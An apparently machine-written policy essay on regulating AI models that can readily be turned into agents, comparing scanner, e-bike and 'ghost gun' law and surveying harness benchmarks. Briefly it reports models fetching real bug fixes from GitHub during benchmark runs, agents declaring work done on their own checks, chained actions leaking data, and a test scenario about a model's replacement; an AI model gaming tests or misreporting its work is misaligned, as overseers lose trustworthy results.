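# Regulating AI systems that can be readily converted from tools into agents

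## Tools, agents and products restricted for what they can become

Most product law covers a product as sold. Some laws also cover a product because a buyer could easily turn it into something the law restricts. Firearms statutes, export controls and rules on precursor chemicals (the ingredients of drugs and explosives) all contain provisions of this kind. AI now poses the same problem, because companies sell models that answer questions, and a customer can use a short program to make the same model act on its answers. A legislature concerned about AI agents therefore has to decide how to treat models that can easily be turned into them.

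### One model, two products

A person who wants to know which files are in a folder can ask a chat model, which writes back a one-line command. The person reads the command, copies it into a terminal and presses Enter, and the computer lists the files. Someone can also connect the same model, without altering it, to a short program. When the person makes the same request, the model writes the same command, but the program runs it at once and sends the list back to the model, which may write another command in response.

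In the worked example in OpenAI's *Local shell*, a documentation page for a feature the company has since replaced, OpenAI's servers return only the command. The customer's own code executes it, in a loop that runs until the model stops requesting actions. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) draw the same contrast for programming in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation. A chatbot displays code for the user to copy and paste, while an agent edits the project files, tests the resulting application and goes back to improve the code.

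An AI model is a trained network that turns an input into an output, here a request into a line of text. Its weights are the numbers that make it up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes, which training adjusts whenever the model makes mistakes. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep them on their own servers and sell API access, which lets a customer's software send requests over the internet and receive outputs.

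The short program in the second case is a harness, which some authors call a scaffold. It gives the model instructions, carries out the actions that the model chooses and feeds back the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for customers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The customer's program sends the model a request and a list of available operations. The model returns a structured message that names one of them. The program performs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

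Engineers call each of those operations a "tool", but in debates about AI policy the word means an AI system that returns an answer and leaves every action to a person. The chat model in the first case is a tool in this policy sense. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human approval. The glossary in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition but adds that an agent makes plans and adapts when outcomes are uncertain.

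Tools and agents are technically not far apart, according to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), which treats a single question and answer as the limiting case of an agent, one that may call its model once and do nothing else. The harness controls what the model sees, which operations it may request and when it must stop. It can require a person's approval before every action or before none, so agency comes in degrees.

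A harness, the software surrounding a model, does not turn every model into a good agent, though. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, calls the harness necessary but not sufficient. Much of an agent's skill comes from the model, and companies now train models for that skill directly by rewarding multi-step plans that succeed. A weak model run in a loop will mostly repeat its mistakes. Researchers can measure how much work it takes to turn a given model into a competent agent.

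The reasons for restricting agents more tightly than tools are their speed and the way their actions combine. Ritchie and colleagues point out that agents with no human in the loop could carry out malicious activities at superhuman speed and scale, even if they are no better than people at each individual step. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) add in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the language model determines which actions an agent takes, how many, and in what order while the agent is running. An agent does nothing wrong by reading a confidential database or by emailing an outsider, but if it does the first and then the second, it may have leaked the data. A person carrying out each step would have a chance to notice the possible leak.

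The market for agents is also large. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025. Sellers would therefore have good reason to look for ways to stay just outside a restriction on agents.

### Four grounds for covering a product

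A law can define the products it restricts by what they do now, what their makers designed them to do, what somebody can easily make them do, or what the person holding them intends to do with them. American law on radio scanners uses all four criteria.

A scanner is a receiver that lets its owner listen to radio traffic, such as the local fire brigade's. In the 1990s, scanners could also pick up mobile phone calls, most of which were still sent as plain analogue voice. *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1998* (House Committee on Commerce, 1998) reviewed the law at the time and proposed tightening it.

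A 1992 statute restricted radio scanners for both their present function and their ease of conversion. It required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, to refuse authorisation to any scanner that could receive cellular frequencies, which an inspector can check by switching the scanner on. It also required the FCC to refuse any scanner that its user could readily alter to receive them. A 1986 statute came closest to restricting devices for their design. It covered devices "primarily useful" for surreptitious interception, which would presumably include a bug disguised as a pen but not an ordinary scanner. The Communications Act restricted equipment for its intended use. It forbade anyone to make or sell equipment while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was intended for unauthorised interception, so the legality of selling the same scanner can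 vary from one sale to the next.

Legislators also combine grounds for restriction. California classifies electric bicycles by their present function. The motor of a Class 2 bicycle stops assisting at 20 miles per hour, and that of a Class 3 bicycle at 28. But a California Highway Patrol bulletin also excludes from the category any vehicle "intended by the manufacturer to be modifiable" to go faster than 20 on motor power alone. This test considers both ease of conversion and the manufacturer's intention. Read literally, it doesn't exclude a bicycle that owners can easily speed up if the manufacturer didn't intend them to and nobody has yet done so. Exclusion can also have mild consequences. A California State Assembly analysis describes a provision under which selling an excluded vehicle as an "e-bike" counts as a misleading statement. The seller may still be able to sell it under another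 name.

### Stopping one step short

A legislature that already has three other grounds for restricting a product might add ease of conversion, mainly because sellers can evade a law that covers only present function. They can remove the last feature, sell the rest and leave the buyer to complete the product.

Before the 1992 statute, more than 22 brands of scanner could receive the cellular bands. If Congress had banned only scanners that could already receive them, manufacturers could have blocked the bands in a way any owner could undo and kept selling the scanners. A rule based on design would not have covered such a scanner, because most of what it receives is lawful to listen to. A rule based on intention would have caught some buyers, but only one at a time and usually after they had eavesdropped. The House Committee on Commerce said that the FCC had enforced the intention provision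 only against satellite cable piracy. A rule based on ease of conversion has a practical advantage over both, because a regulator can judge a design once, before anyone buys the product.

A law that covers convertible products needs a word like "readily", which can make its scope too broad or too narrow. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists requirements for legal definitions. A definition must not be over-inclusive, covering cases that need no regulation given the law's objective, or under-inclusive, leaving out cases that do. For convertible products, an over-inclusive definition would burden harmless products that nobody would convert or whose conversion would hurt nobody, while an under-inclusive one would leave dangerous products outside the law.

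At first, the restriction on scanners covered too few of them. The FCC had a rule defining "readily altered", but at a hearing in February 1997, more than four years after the statute, a demonstration showed the committee how easily someone could modify a scanner from an ordinary shop. The committee's bill would have had the FCC consider a stricter reading that required makers to build scanners in a way that effectively precluded alteration. It would also have dropped the words "by the user" from the statute, which would have removed the question of whose skill counts. Those words are still in the United States Code.

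The committee also worried that the bill would cover too much. Radio amateurs routinely alter their equipment, and much of that is legal. The report on the bill therefore stated that amateurs could still modify amplifiers for the bands open to them, and that dealers could still tell them about permitted changes. Because hobbyists want to buy radios they can alter, over-coverage is hard to avoid by drafting alone.

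A legislature that reads "readily" more strictly or more loosely reduces one error but increases the other. The right reading also changes over time, because a product that is hard to convert one year may be easy to convert a few years later, even if the product itself hasn't changed. In 1998, equipment for intercepting digital calls cost $10,000 to $30,000, against about $200 for an analogue scanner, and one stated purpose of the bill was to stop a market for cheaper digital scanners from developing. Schuett also wants definitions to be both precise and flexible, and "readily" is flexible but arguably not precise.

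### Ease of conversion as a ground for AI models

Suppose a legislature restricts agents, or some class of them. In the vocabulary of convertible products, the agent is then the restricted form, and the model as the customer buys it is the base product. Building or downloading a harness is the conversion, and the customer who does so is the converter. A convertibility test is a rule that covers the model because this conversion is easy. To work for AI models, such a test would have to cover all the models whose conversion matters without covering every model that can write a line of code.

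AI models are already hard to place among the four grounds. According to its current documentation, OpenAI lets customers of its GPT-6 Astra model choose where commands run. If they run on OpenAI's servers, the company is selling a product that acts, and the product's present function is enough to cover it. If they run on the customer's machine, the company is selling only text from the same model, one step short of a product that acts.

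The ground of design also covers more models than one might expect. Anthropic publishes standard formats for operations such as running commands and editing files, and says it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact formats. It would be odd to describe Claude as a tool that customers happen to convert into an agent. Ease of conversion matters most for models offered only to answer questions, and for sellers who would start offering their models that way if the law exempted those who did.

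A convertibility test is harder to write for AI than for scanners. A scanner rule can name a frequency band, but the restricted form of an AI model has no comparable boundary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act contains no legal definition of "agent". The paper describes the omission as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems by their function and includes "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of them.

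An AI model also has no obvious part to seal against conversion. The FCC's 1999 rules required makers of scanners to put the filtering circuitry out of reach (Federal Register, 1999), but the harness that turns a model into an agent sits outside the model and works on its ordinary output. Anthropic advises developers who extract decisions from a model's free text to use its structured format instead, because the structure belongs there. This is engineering advice, but it implies that a seller who removed the structured format would make conversion clumsier without preventing it. People have long disputed whether anyone can build an AI system that stays a tool.

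Testing the base product may not help much either. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) compares two kinds of input. In a questionnaire, the model reads a tidy description of a dilemma, in which it learns from an email that its developer will replace it tomorrow. A deployed agent receives a raw stream of documents and chat messages, and its harness turns its output into real actions. A regulator who examined only the questionnaire answers could clear a model and learn little about the agent that a customer builds from it.

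A scanner maker loses control of the scanner once it is sold, but a company that sells API access to a model keeps the weights, receives every request and can cut a customer off. The law could therefore require continuing supervision of these models as well as a judgement before sale. Developers of open-weight models do not have this control, since anyone who has downloaded one can use and modify it without restriction.

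Other bodies of law, covering guns, machine tools and chemicals rather than radios, have had decades to develop the meaning of "readily" and similar terms. In 1999 the FCC also decided to keep parts of its scanner files confidential, including schematic diagrams and details of the measures against modification, because they would help people modify the scanners. For the same reason, this section describes the tests and outcomes of the legal cases that follow, but not how to carry out the conversions.

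## What it takes to turn a language model into an agent

The plans for turning a language model into an agent are public, unlike the scanner schematics that the FCC withheld. mini-SWE-agent, a free program by researchers at Princeton and Stanford, is a complete harness with a core of about 100 lines of Python. It lets the model act only by running commands on a computer's command line. Its developers also publish a tutorial on building minimal agents.

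### The loop

A post by SWE-bench (2025), the developers' benchmark project, prints the whole core. A run goes like this:

1. The program starts a list of messages with a general instruction and the task, such as a report of a fault in some software.
2. It sends the list to the model, which writes back its reasoning and one command.
3. It picks the command out of the reply and runs it.
4. It adds whatever the computer printed to the end of the list.
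5. It returns to step 2, unless the model has used an agreed command to signal that the work is finished.

The model keeps no memory between calls. The growing list is its only record of the job, so the program resends the whole list at every step.

Many of the other lines deal with mishaps. If a reply contains no command, or several, the program adds a message asking for exactly one and carries on. The version for benchmark tests stops any command that runs for more than 60 seconds, tells the model to try another, and ends the run after 250 steps or $3 of spending. None of the code specifies how to repair software. The written instructions for those tests suggest a routine (find the relevant files, reproduce the fault, edit the code, check the repair), but the model has to work out every command itself. Anthropic described a typical run with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a similar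 harness. The model looked through the project, wrote a script that reproduced the fault, edited the source code, ran the script again and submitted its work after 12 steps. Other runs took more than 100 steps.

mini-SWE-agent reads the commands from ordinary text, so it does not need the structured format that companies provide for requesting operations. The project page of mini-swe-agent says that it works with "literally any model".

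Such agents have usually been tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A fix counts if it passes tests, hidden from the agent, that came with the human programmer's fix. According to SWE-bench, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% in July 2025. lieret (2025), one of the developers, wrote in *Mini-swe-agent achieves 65% on SWE-bench in 100 lines of python* that the model was Claude Sonnet 4, and that Anthropic had reported 70% with a harness it never published.

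Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives 72.7%, so the gap was closer to 8 points than 5. The gap was also between two simple programs, since Anthropic's harness gave the model only a command line and a file editor. Anthropic reached 80.2% by using more computing power. It had the model attempt each problem several times, discarded the attempts that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to pick the best of the rest.

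Running the agent was cheap too. In a SWE-bench run, GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, went through the whole set in about an hour and a half for $18 and scored only about 5 points below GPT-5.

### Swapping one harness for another

A hundred lines of code may be enough to make an agent, but a commercial harness could still make a much better one. Liu and Han (2026) tested this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* with seven models, from a small Qwen model run on their own machines to Claude Opus 5.5. They put each model into Claude Code (Anthropic's commercial coding agent), OpenCode (an open-source rival) and mini-SWE-agent. At each step, Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions and tool descriptions, OpenCode about 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent about 800.

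Most earlier comparisons tested each combination of model and harness only once, but a model in an unchanged harness does not solve the same tasks every time. Liu and Han cite a study in which the scores from ten runs of one set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 6 points. They therefore reran all seven models with nothing changed, five of them in all three harnesses, to see whether switching harnesses altered the results more than repeating a run did.

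They split the usable tasks into the 45 hardest, which all seven models attempted, and 447 others, which four models attempted. They also cut off internet access, because in early runs DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The table gives the percentage of the larger set that each model solved. Where there are two figures, the second is from a rerun.

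| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1 | 82.7 / 84.0 | 78.2 | 69.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1 | 82.7 / 80.9 | 79.3 | 71.5 / 70.3 |
| OpenCode | 93.4 | 82.9 / 84.3 | 70.1 | 66.6 |

Averaged over these four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from -0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, none of the three harnesses was reliably best across the seven models. Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of those tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning them with nothing changed, while changing the model altered 26%. Liu and Han also tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without its command line, and in a year-old release. In each case, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal score on the hard set.

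Two pairings of model and harness did stand out. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the maximum length, as Claude Code did. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit helped, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. It solved 27 of 45 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with that model.

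The study cannot rule out small advantages, because even with 445 scorable tasks, a single run per harness does not reliably detect a difference below about 5 points for one model. The choice of harness did affect cost. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, for no detectable gain in tasks solved.

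METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, had reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a simple loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in a METR harness that proposes and rates several actions before carrying one out. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code outperformed the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex outperformed the METR harness in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The products may have been at a disadvantage, since people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

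SWE-bench Verified has become too easy to separate the best models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks from a successor benchmark. The task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%, and nearly all the rest was variation from run to run. One model, Inkling, was more sensitive to the harness than the others, solving 91.6% of the tasks in the OpenCode harness but 84.1% in Pi. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent, so a free harness and a model with downloadable weights were enough for almost the whole set.

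The figure of 0.3% suggests that a very simple loop already provides most of what an elaborate one does, at least for repairing software. It does not show that a model can act without a loop, because all these studies compare one harness with another and none tests a model without a harness.

### Where the harness matters more

Other researchers have found that the harness has a much larger effect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. They cite a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software tasks in one harness and 34% in another, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. In their own experiment, with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks, changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while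 changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model, whereas in the data of Dan and colleagues the model accounted for about nine times as much as the harness.

Much of this disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. The leaderboard gap is between SWE-agent, a harness built for repairing software, and a general-purpose harness, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that public harnesses differ in many ways at once. In their experiment, they deliberately made the weakest harness poor at recovering from errors. They stopped every run after 50 steps, which is a tight limit given that mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps with one DeepSeek model in Liu and Han's tests on the hardest tasks. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, which left little room for differences between models to affect the results.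 That choice suits a claim about comparable models, but the ratio of 7.8 would not hold between a weak model and a strong one.

Differences in the available tools can also be mistaken for effects of the loop. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require web research and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions in a plain loop and 84% in a harness that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. But the plain loop also lacked a text editor and had a web browser instead of the other harness's web search. Scores can differ between harnesses even when the tools are identical, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did by about 11 points.

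A low score sometimes results from how a harness connects to the test. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A shortage of memory can matter as much. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of text at a time, little more than the instructions that Claude Code sends with each step. Under that limit, a harness that shortened old results and responded to stalled work solved 72 of 169 tasks, while one that kept the full conversation solved 43.

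The harness effects that are hardest to explain away appear in difficult, open-ended work. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks with a limit of eight hours each. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of them in the OpenHands harness but only 30% in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved more in Pi (60%) than in OpenHands (49%). Records of the runs suggest that a few rules for handling failure contributed to these differences. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, so 34 runs across two benchmarks hung on a command that never returned. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, which stopped 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) likewise found that each harness had its own typical ways of failing, which stayed largely the same when the model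 changed.

A good model can evidently perform badly in a poor or unsuitable harness. That does not make conversion hard, because some of the high-scoring harnesses are free to download, and someone converting a model can try several and keep the best. A regulator would have to do the same, because testing Claude Opus 5 on these tasks only in Pi would have shown about half the success rate that a customer could get with OpenHands.

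### How the ability to act moved into the weights

The same hundred lines would have achieved much less a few years earlier. AutoGPT, an open-source harness from spring 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar loop and became known for repeating itself and losing track of its goal. lieret recalls that developers had optimised the models of 2024 for chat and "not much else", so harnesses had to be complicated to get useful work out of them. SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, had special commands and interfaces for the model. In March 2024 it solved 12.47% of the original SWE-bench, a larger and less carefully screened set than SWE-bench Verified.

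Later that year an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% on SWE-bench Verified, when no model had passed 50%. Anthropic noted that it corrected itself more often than older models and was less likely to repeat the same mistake. Work on the harness still raised scores substantially. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on this benchmark when researchers made little effort to draw out its abilities, and 62.2% when they made a great deal of effort.

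Developers then changed what they trained models to do. A language model first learns to predict text, and chat training teaches it to write answers that people rate highly. Neither gives it much practice at acting, seeing the result and trying something else. To provide that practice, developers run the model in a loop on many tasks whose outcomes a computer can check, such as fixing software bugs that come with tests. The model attempts each task repeatedly, and training adjusts its weights to make the kinds of action found in successful attempts more likely.

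*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now train behaviours such as planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors into a model's parameters, and calls this agent-native training.

Harnesses became simpler as a result, at least for some uses. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a separate planning tool for its SWE-bench tests but dropped it for Claude 4. Mini-swe-agent's developers write that much of the special tooling they built in 2024 is no longer necessary for a useful agent. The models now also do most of the work of recovering from failures. Li and colleagues examined 192 responses to failures in matched runs and found that the model had initiated 180 without prompting from the harness.

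Zhang and colleagues object that commercial harnesses have grown more complex as models have improved, and that no model can correct an error unless the harness reports it. The second point is true of any agent, but mini-SWE-agent needs only a few lines of code to report errors. A stronger reservation is that a trained ability can depend on the setting where the model learned it. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the same models before fine-tuning varied far less between harnesses.

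The product that the customer buys therefore now contains most of the difficult part of an agent. Converting it would take little time, skill or equipment, which are among the factors courts weigh when they judge gun kits. The conversion could be harder for a model that had never had such training, and some researchers propose building AI systems without agency.

### What a harness does not supply

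Benchmarks make conversion look more complete than it is, because each task begins with the software installed and the agent able to use the command line. Outside a test, someone has to set up that environment.

A harness doesn't include the accounts an agent needs. Using a commercial model requires an API key, which the provider can refuse or revoke. To send an email or buy something, the agent needs access to an email or payment account. It also needs permission for each action, since an account may let its holder read files but not delete them. Permissions can be a weak barrier on a personal computer, where a harness that the owner runs without restrictions can read and change whatever the owner can, possibly including saved passwords. A company can give an agent its own account with much narrower rights.

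Long tasks also cost far more than the roughly four cents per problem spent running GPT-5-mini on SWE-bench. In the tests by Li and colleagues on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in the Pi harness and $19.94 in another harness, where it solved fewer tasks. A converter who wants to run thousands of agents needs enough money to cover such costs for each one.

Open-weight models can be used without an API key, but somebody still has to run them. Liu and Han ran the two Qwen models themselves and bought access to the other five from their developers. The largest open-weight models need servers with several specialised chips, which few individuals own. A converter can rent such servers, but their owner is then another supplier who can refuse service.

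Reliability over long tasks is the hardest thing to add from outside the model. An agent that got 99% of its steps right but could never recover from a mistake would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Real agents can recover, and in the runs that Li and colleagues examined, diagnosis or a targeted repair resolved the problem in 116 of 133 cases. Even so, the best of their 22 combinations of model and harness solved only 60% of Terminal-Bench 4. Kimi K3, which had solved almost all of Dan and colleagues' tasks, solved 29% at best. Many of the remaining failures came at the end, when the agent treated its own check as proof that it had finished.

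A customer can reduce such failures with a better-suited harness, but much of the improvement has come from new models. mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025, and the following year it solved 93% of a slightly easier subset of those tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Users switch models by changing one line of its configuration file.

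## Gun kits and the meaning of "readily"

American courts have argued over the word "readily" in gun cases for more than fifty years. It appears in the Gun Control Act of 1968, which requires people who make, import or deal in firearms to hold a federal licence, record their sales and check the background of private buyers. Makers and importers must also put a serial number on each firearm, which helps police trace guns used in crimes. These duties all depend on what counts as a firearm.

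### The definition and the eight factors

The Act's definition covers "any weapon (including a starter gun) which will or is designed to or may ...". A weapon can therefore qualify through its present function, its design or the ease of converting it. The definition separately covers the "frame or receiver" of such a weapon, the main structural part that holds the firing mechanism, even if it is sold alone.

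In 1968 few people could make a reliable gun at home, because the equipment and materials cost too much. 3D printing and reinforced polymers changed that, and companies began selling kits of parts with an unfinished frame or receiver. Some sellers said these kits were not firearms, so they sold them without a licence, a background check or a serial number. Police submitted about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

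The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded with a rule in 2022. It extended the definition of a firearm to any weapon parts kit that is designed to become a working gun or that someone may "readily" complete, assemble, restore or otherwise convert into one. It did the same for partly finished frames and receivers. In the rule, "readily" describes a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though it need not be the quickest or easiest one available. The rule lists eight relevant factors:

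1. Time: how long the work takes.
2. Ease: how difficult it is.
3. Expertise: what knowledge and skills it requires.
4. Equipment: what tools it requires.
5. Parts availability: whether the converter needs more parts, and how easily they can get them.
6. Expense: how much it costs.
7. Scope: how much of the object has to change.
8. Feasibility: whether the work would damage or destroy the object, or make it malfunction.

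The list of factors has no weights or cut-off points. ATF first proposed the definition in *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2021). According to Small Arms Review, the proposed wording stated that no single factor was controlling. The final text drops that phrase without replacing it.

The rule doesn't cover raw material, such as an unformed block of metal. For anything further along, ATF may also consider the tools, templates, instructions and marketing materials that the seller supplies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), anyone who asks ATF to classify an unfinished item must submit these materials with it. The rule doesn't ban kits, and people who build guns for their own use still don't have to mark them. The rule places the burden on the seller of the base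 product rather than the converter.

### The kit that took 21 minutes

Gun makers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect, arguing that the Act could never cover a parts kit, however complete or easy to assemble. The lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed their decision 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion focused on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. An ATF tester who had never seen the kit used common tools and public YouTube videos to make a working pistol from it in 21 minutes. Gorsuch then analyzed the statute in two steps, because how readily a product converts matters only if it is a "weapon."

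On the first step, he argued that "weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for a thing that people make. People usually apply such nouns according to an object's intended function, so they use them for unfinished objects when that function is obvious. A novelist may ask a friend's opinion of her new novel when it is still a manuscript, and someone may say he bought a table at IKEA when it still needs hours of assembly. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. The kit's intended function was just as obvious, and was clear from its name.

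The statute also supported him. It lists starter guns as weapons, although they normally fire blanks at sporting events. It also covers weapons that are merely "designed" to fire or can be converted to do so, which would make no sense if only working guns were weapons.

The starter gun also gives a benchmark for "readily". Its barrel is deliberately blocked, so it can't fire bullets as sold, and makers generally don't design it to. Congress still included it in the definition, which it can meet only by being readily convertible. An earlier appeals court had found that a person with no specialised knowledge could convert one in less than an hour with a tool from a hardware shop. The Polymer80 kit took no more time, effort, skill or equipment than that, so it had to qualify too.

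Comparison with a starter gun helps define "readily", but it can only show that something qualifies, not that it doesn't. Anything as easy to convert as a starter gun is readily convertible. The comparison doesn't settle whether a kit that takes five hours is, or one that takes 30 minutes on a milling machine.

Gorsuch acknowledged the gap and compared it to the ancient problem of the heap. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, nobody can say which grain's removal means it is no longer a heap. Just as a few lines are not a novel and a pile of logs is not a table, some kits will be too incomplete, or take too much work to complete, to count as weapons. The Supreme Court left those kits for later cases.

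It could do so because the challengers had attacked the rule "on its face", before ATF had applied it to anyone. The majority assumed that such a challenge fails if the rule is consistent with the statute for at least some products. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, thought this far too lenient. If a statute defined a motorcycle as a two-wheeled motor vehicle with pedals, and an agency added that the term includes any motorised vehicle, the agency's definition would be plainly wrong. Yet it would survive, because some motorised vehicles are motorcycles. The majority said it was only accepting the parties' framing. But government lawyers have since argued for the same standard in other cases, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Update on VanDerStok "Deference"* (2025).

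Justice Samuel Alito's dissent was almost entirely about this procedural point. He agreed that the statute covers the 21-minute kit, which he called "all-but-assembled", and a frame that a novice could finish within minutes. So eight justices agreed that the statute covers the clearest cases, but none said where the unclear ones begin.

### The case against covering kits

Thomas argued that a box of unfinished parts is not a "weapon", which dictionaries of the 1960s defined as something to fight with. On his reading, the words about ready conversion apply only to things that are already weapons, and determine which of those are firearms. He saw the starter gun as an exception that Congress had to write in because the ordinary meaning of "weapon" would not have covered it. He added that starter guns and dismantled rifles usually have working frames, while the kits do not. The majority replied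 that nothing in the Act requires a working frame, and that a gun missing only one easily added screw in its frame would surely be readily convertible.

Thomas had a better argument about frames and receivers sold alone. Congress wrote "readily be converted" into the clause on weapons and used comparably broad language for silencers and destructive devices, but not for frames. ATF had also told a New York court in January 2021 that an unfinished frame is not a firearm just because someone can readily convert it into a frame. The majority answered that "frame" is an artifact noun too, and that another section of the Act uses the word for items with no finished or conventional frame. ATF had also treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades. The challengers said they did not object to that practice, so the remaining dispute was about how unfinished a frame could be.

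The most troubling consequence Thomas raised concerned the AR-15, the most popular semi-automatic rifle in the United States. A separate law, the National Firearms Act of 1934, restricts machine guns, including their frames and receivers. If "receiver" includes anything that someone can turn into a receiver, an ordinary AR-15 receiver might count as an unfinished machine-gun receiver, and millions of owners would be committing a crime. The majority called the fear misplaced because the two statutes use different language to address different problems, and because the government had stated that AR-15 receivers do not qualify. Only the first reason is a legal limit, since the government could change its position.

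Thomas also objected to considering the accessories that come with a receiver when deciding whether it is a firearm. He included photographs of two unfinished receivers, one alone and one with drill bits and a jig, a device that guides the tools. Under the rule, only the receiver with the accessories was a firearm, although both pieces of metal were in the same condition. The majority left open whether accessories should count, as well. The question matters for AI models because a company can publish identical weights with or without a harness.

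### How many hours is "readily"?

The machine-gun statute has its own version of the test, covering a weapon that shoots automatically, is designed to, or "can be readily restored" to do so. In a ruling on the KG-9 pistol, ATF interpreted "restored" literally, as applying to guns that once fired automatically and no longer do. A gun that had never fired automatically could still count as "designed" to if its features made it simple to modify for automatic fire, and ATF classified the KG-9 as a machine gun on that ground.

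The choice of verb therefore narrows the law a good deal. A rule about AI models that could be "restored" to agents would cover a model that its developer had trained to act and then restricted to chat, but not one that had never been able to act competently, even if someone could easily teach it to.

Courts in these cases have held that a weapon can be "readily" restored even when the work would take hours. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court accepted a restoration that would take an eight-hour working day in a properly equipped machine shop. Two appeals courts considered M14 rifles in 2006. One accepted about two hours of work with ordinary tools, and the other up to six hours. In *United States v. Dodson* (2013), the court accepted 90 minutes.

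But the government lost in *United States v. Seven Misc. Firearms* (1980), where the guns included a German military rifle without a barrel. Replacement barrels and some of the specialised equipment needed for the work were not available in the United States. The court found that the guns could not be readily restored, because the work required a master gunsmith and about $65,000 of equipment.

An eight-hour job can thus count as "readily" done when parts and equipment are at hand, and a shorter one might not if they are unobtainable. A number of hours means little without knowing who is doing the work and with what. The court that accepted six hours for an M14 made the same point, and it listed factors, from time to feasibility, that ATF copied almost word for word into the 2022 rule.

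### Too vague to enforce

When commenters on the proposed rule complained that "readily" was too vague, ATF replied that courts had repeatedly upheld the word in the machine-gun definition, and it cited a 1973 Connecticut decision. In a July brief, Defense Distributed (2025), which sells gun kits and unfinished frames, rejected the comparison. It borrowed one judge's description of the older cases as a "mishmash" of precedents from two different statutes.

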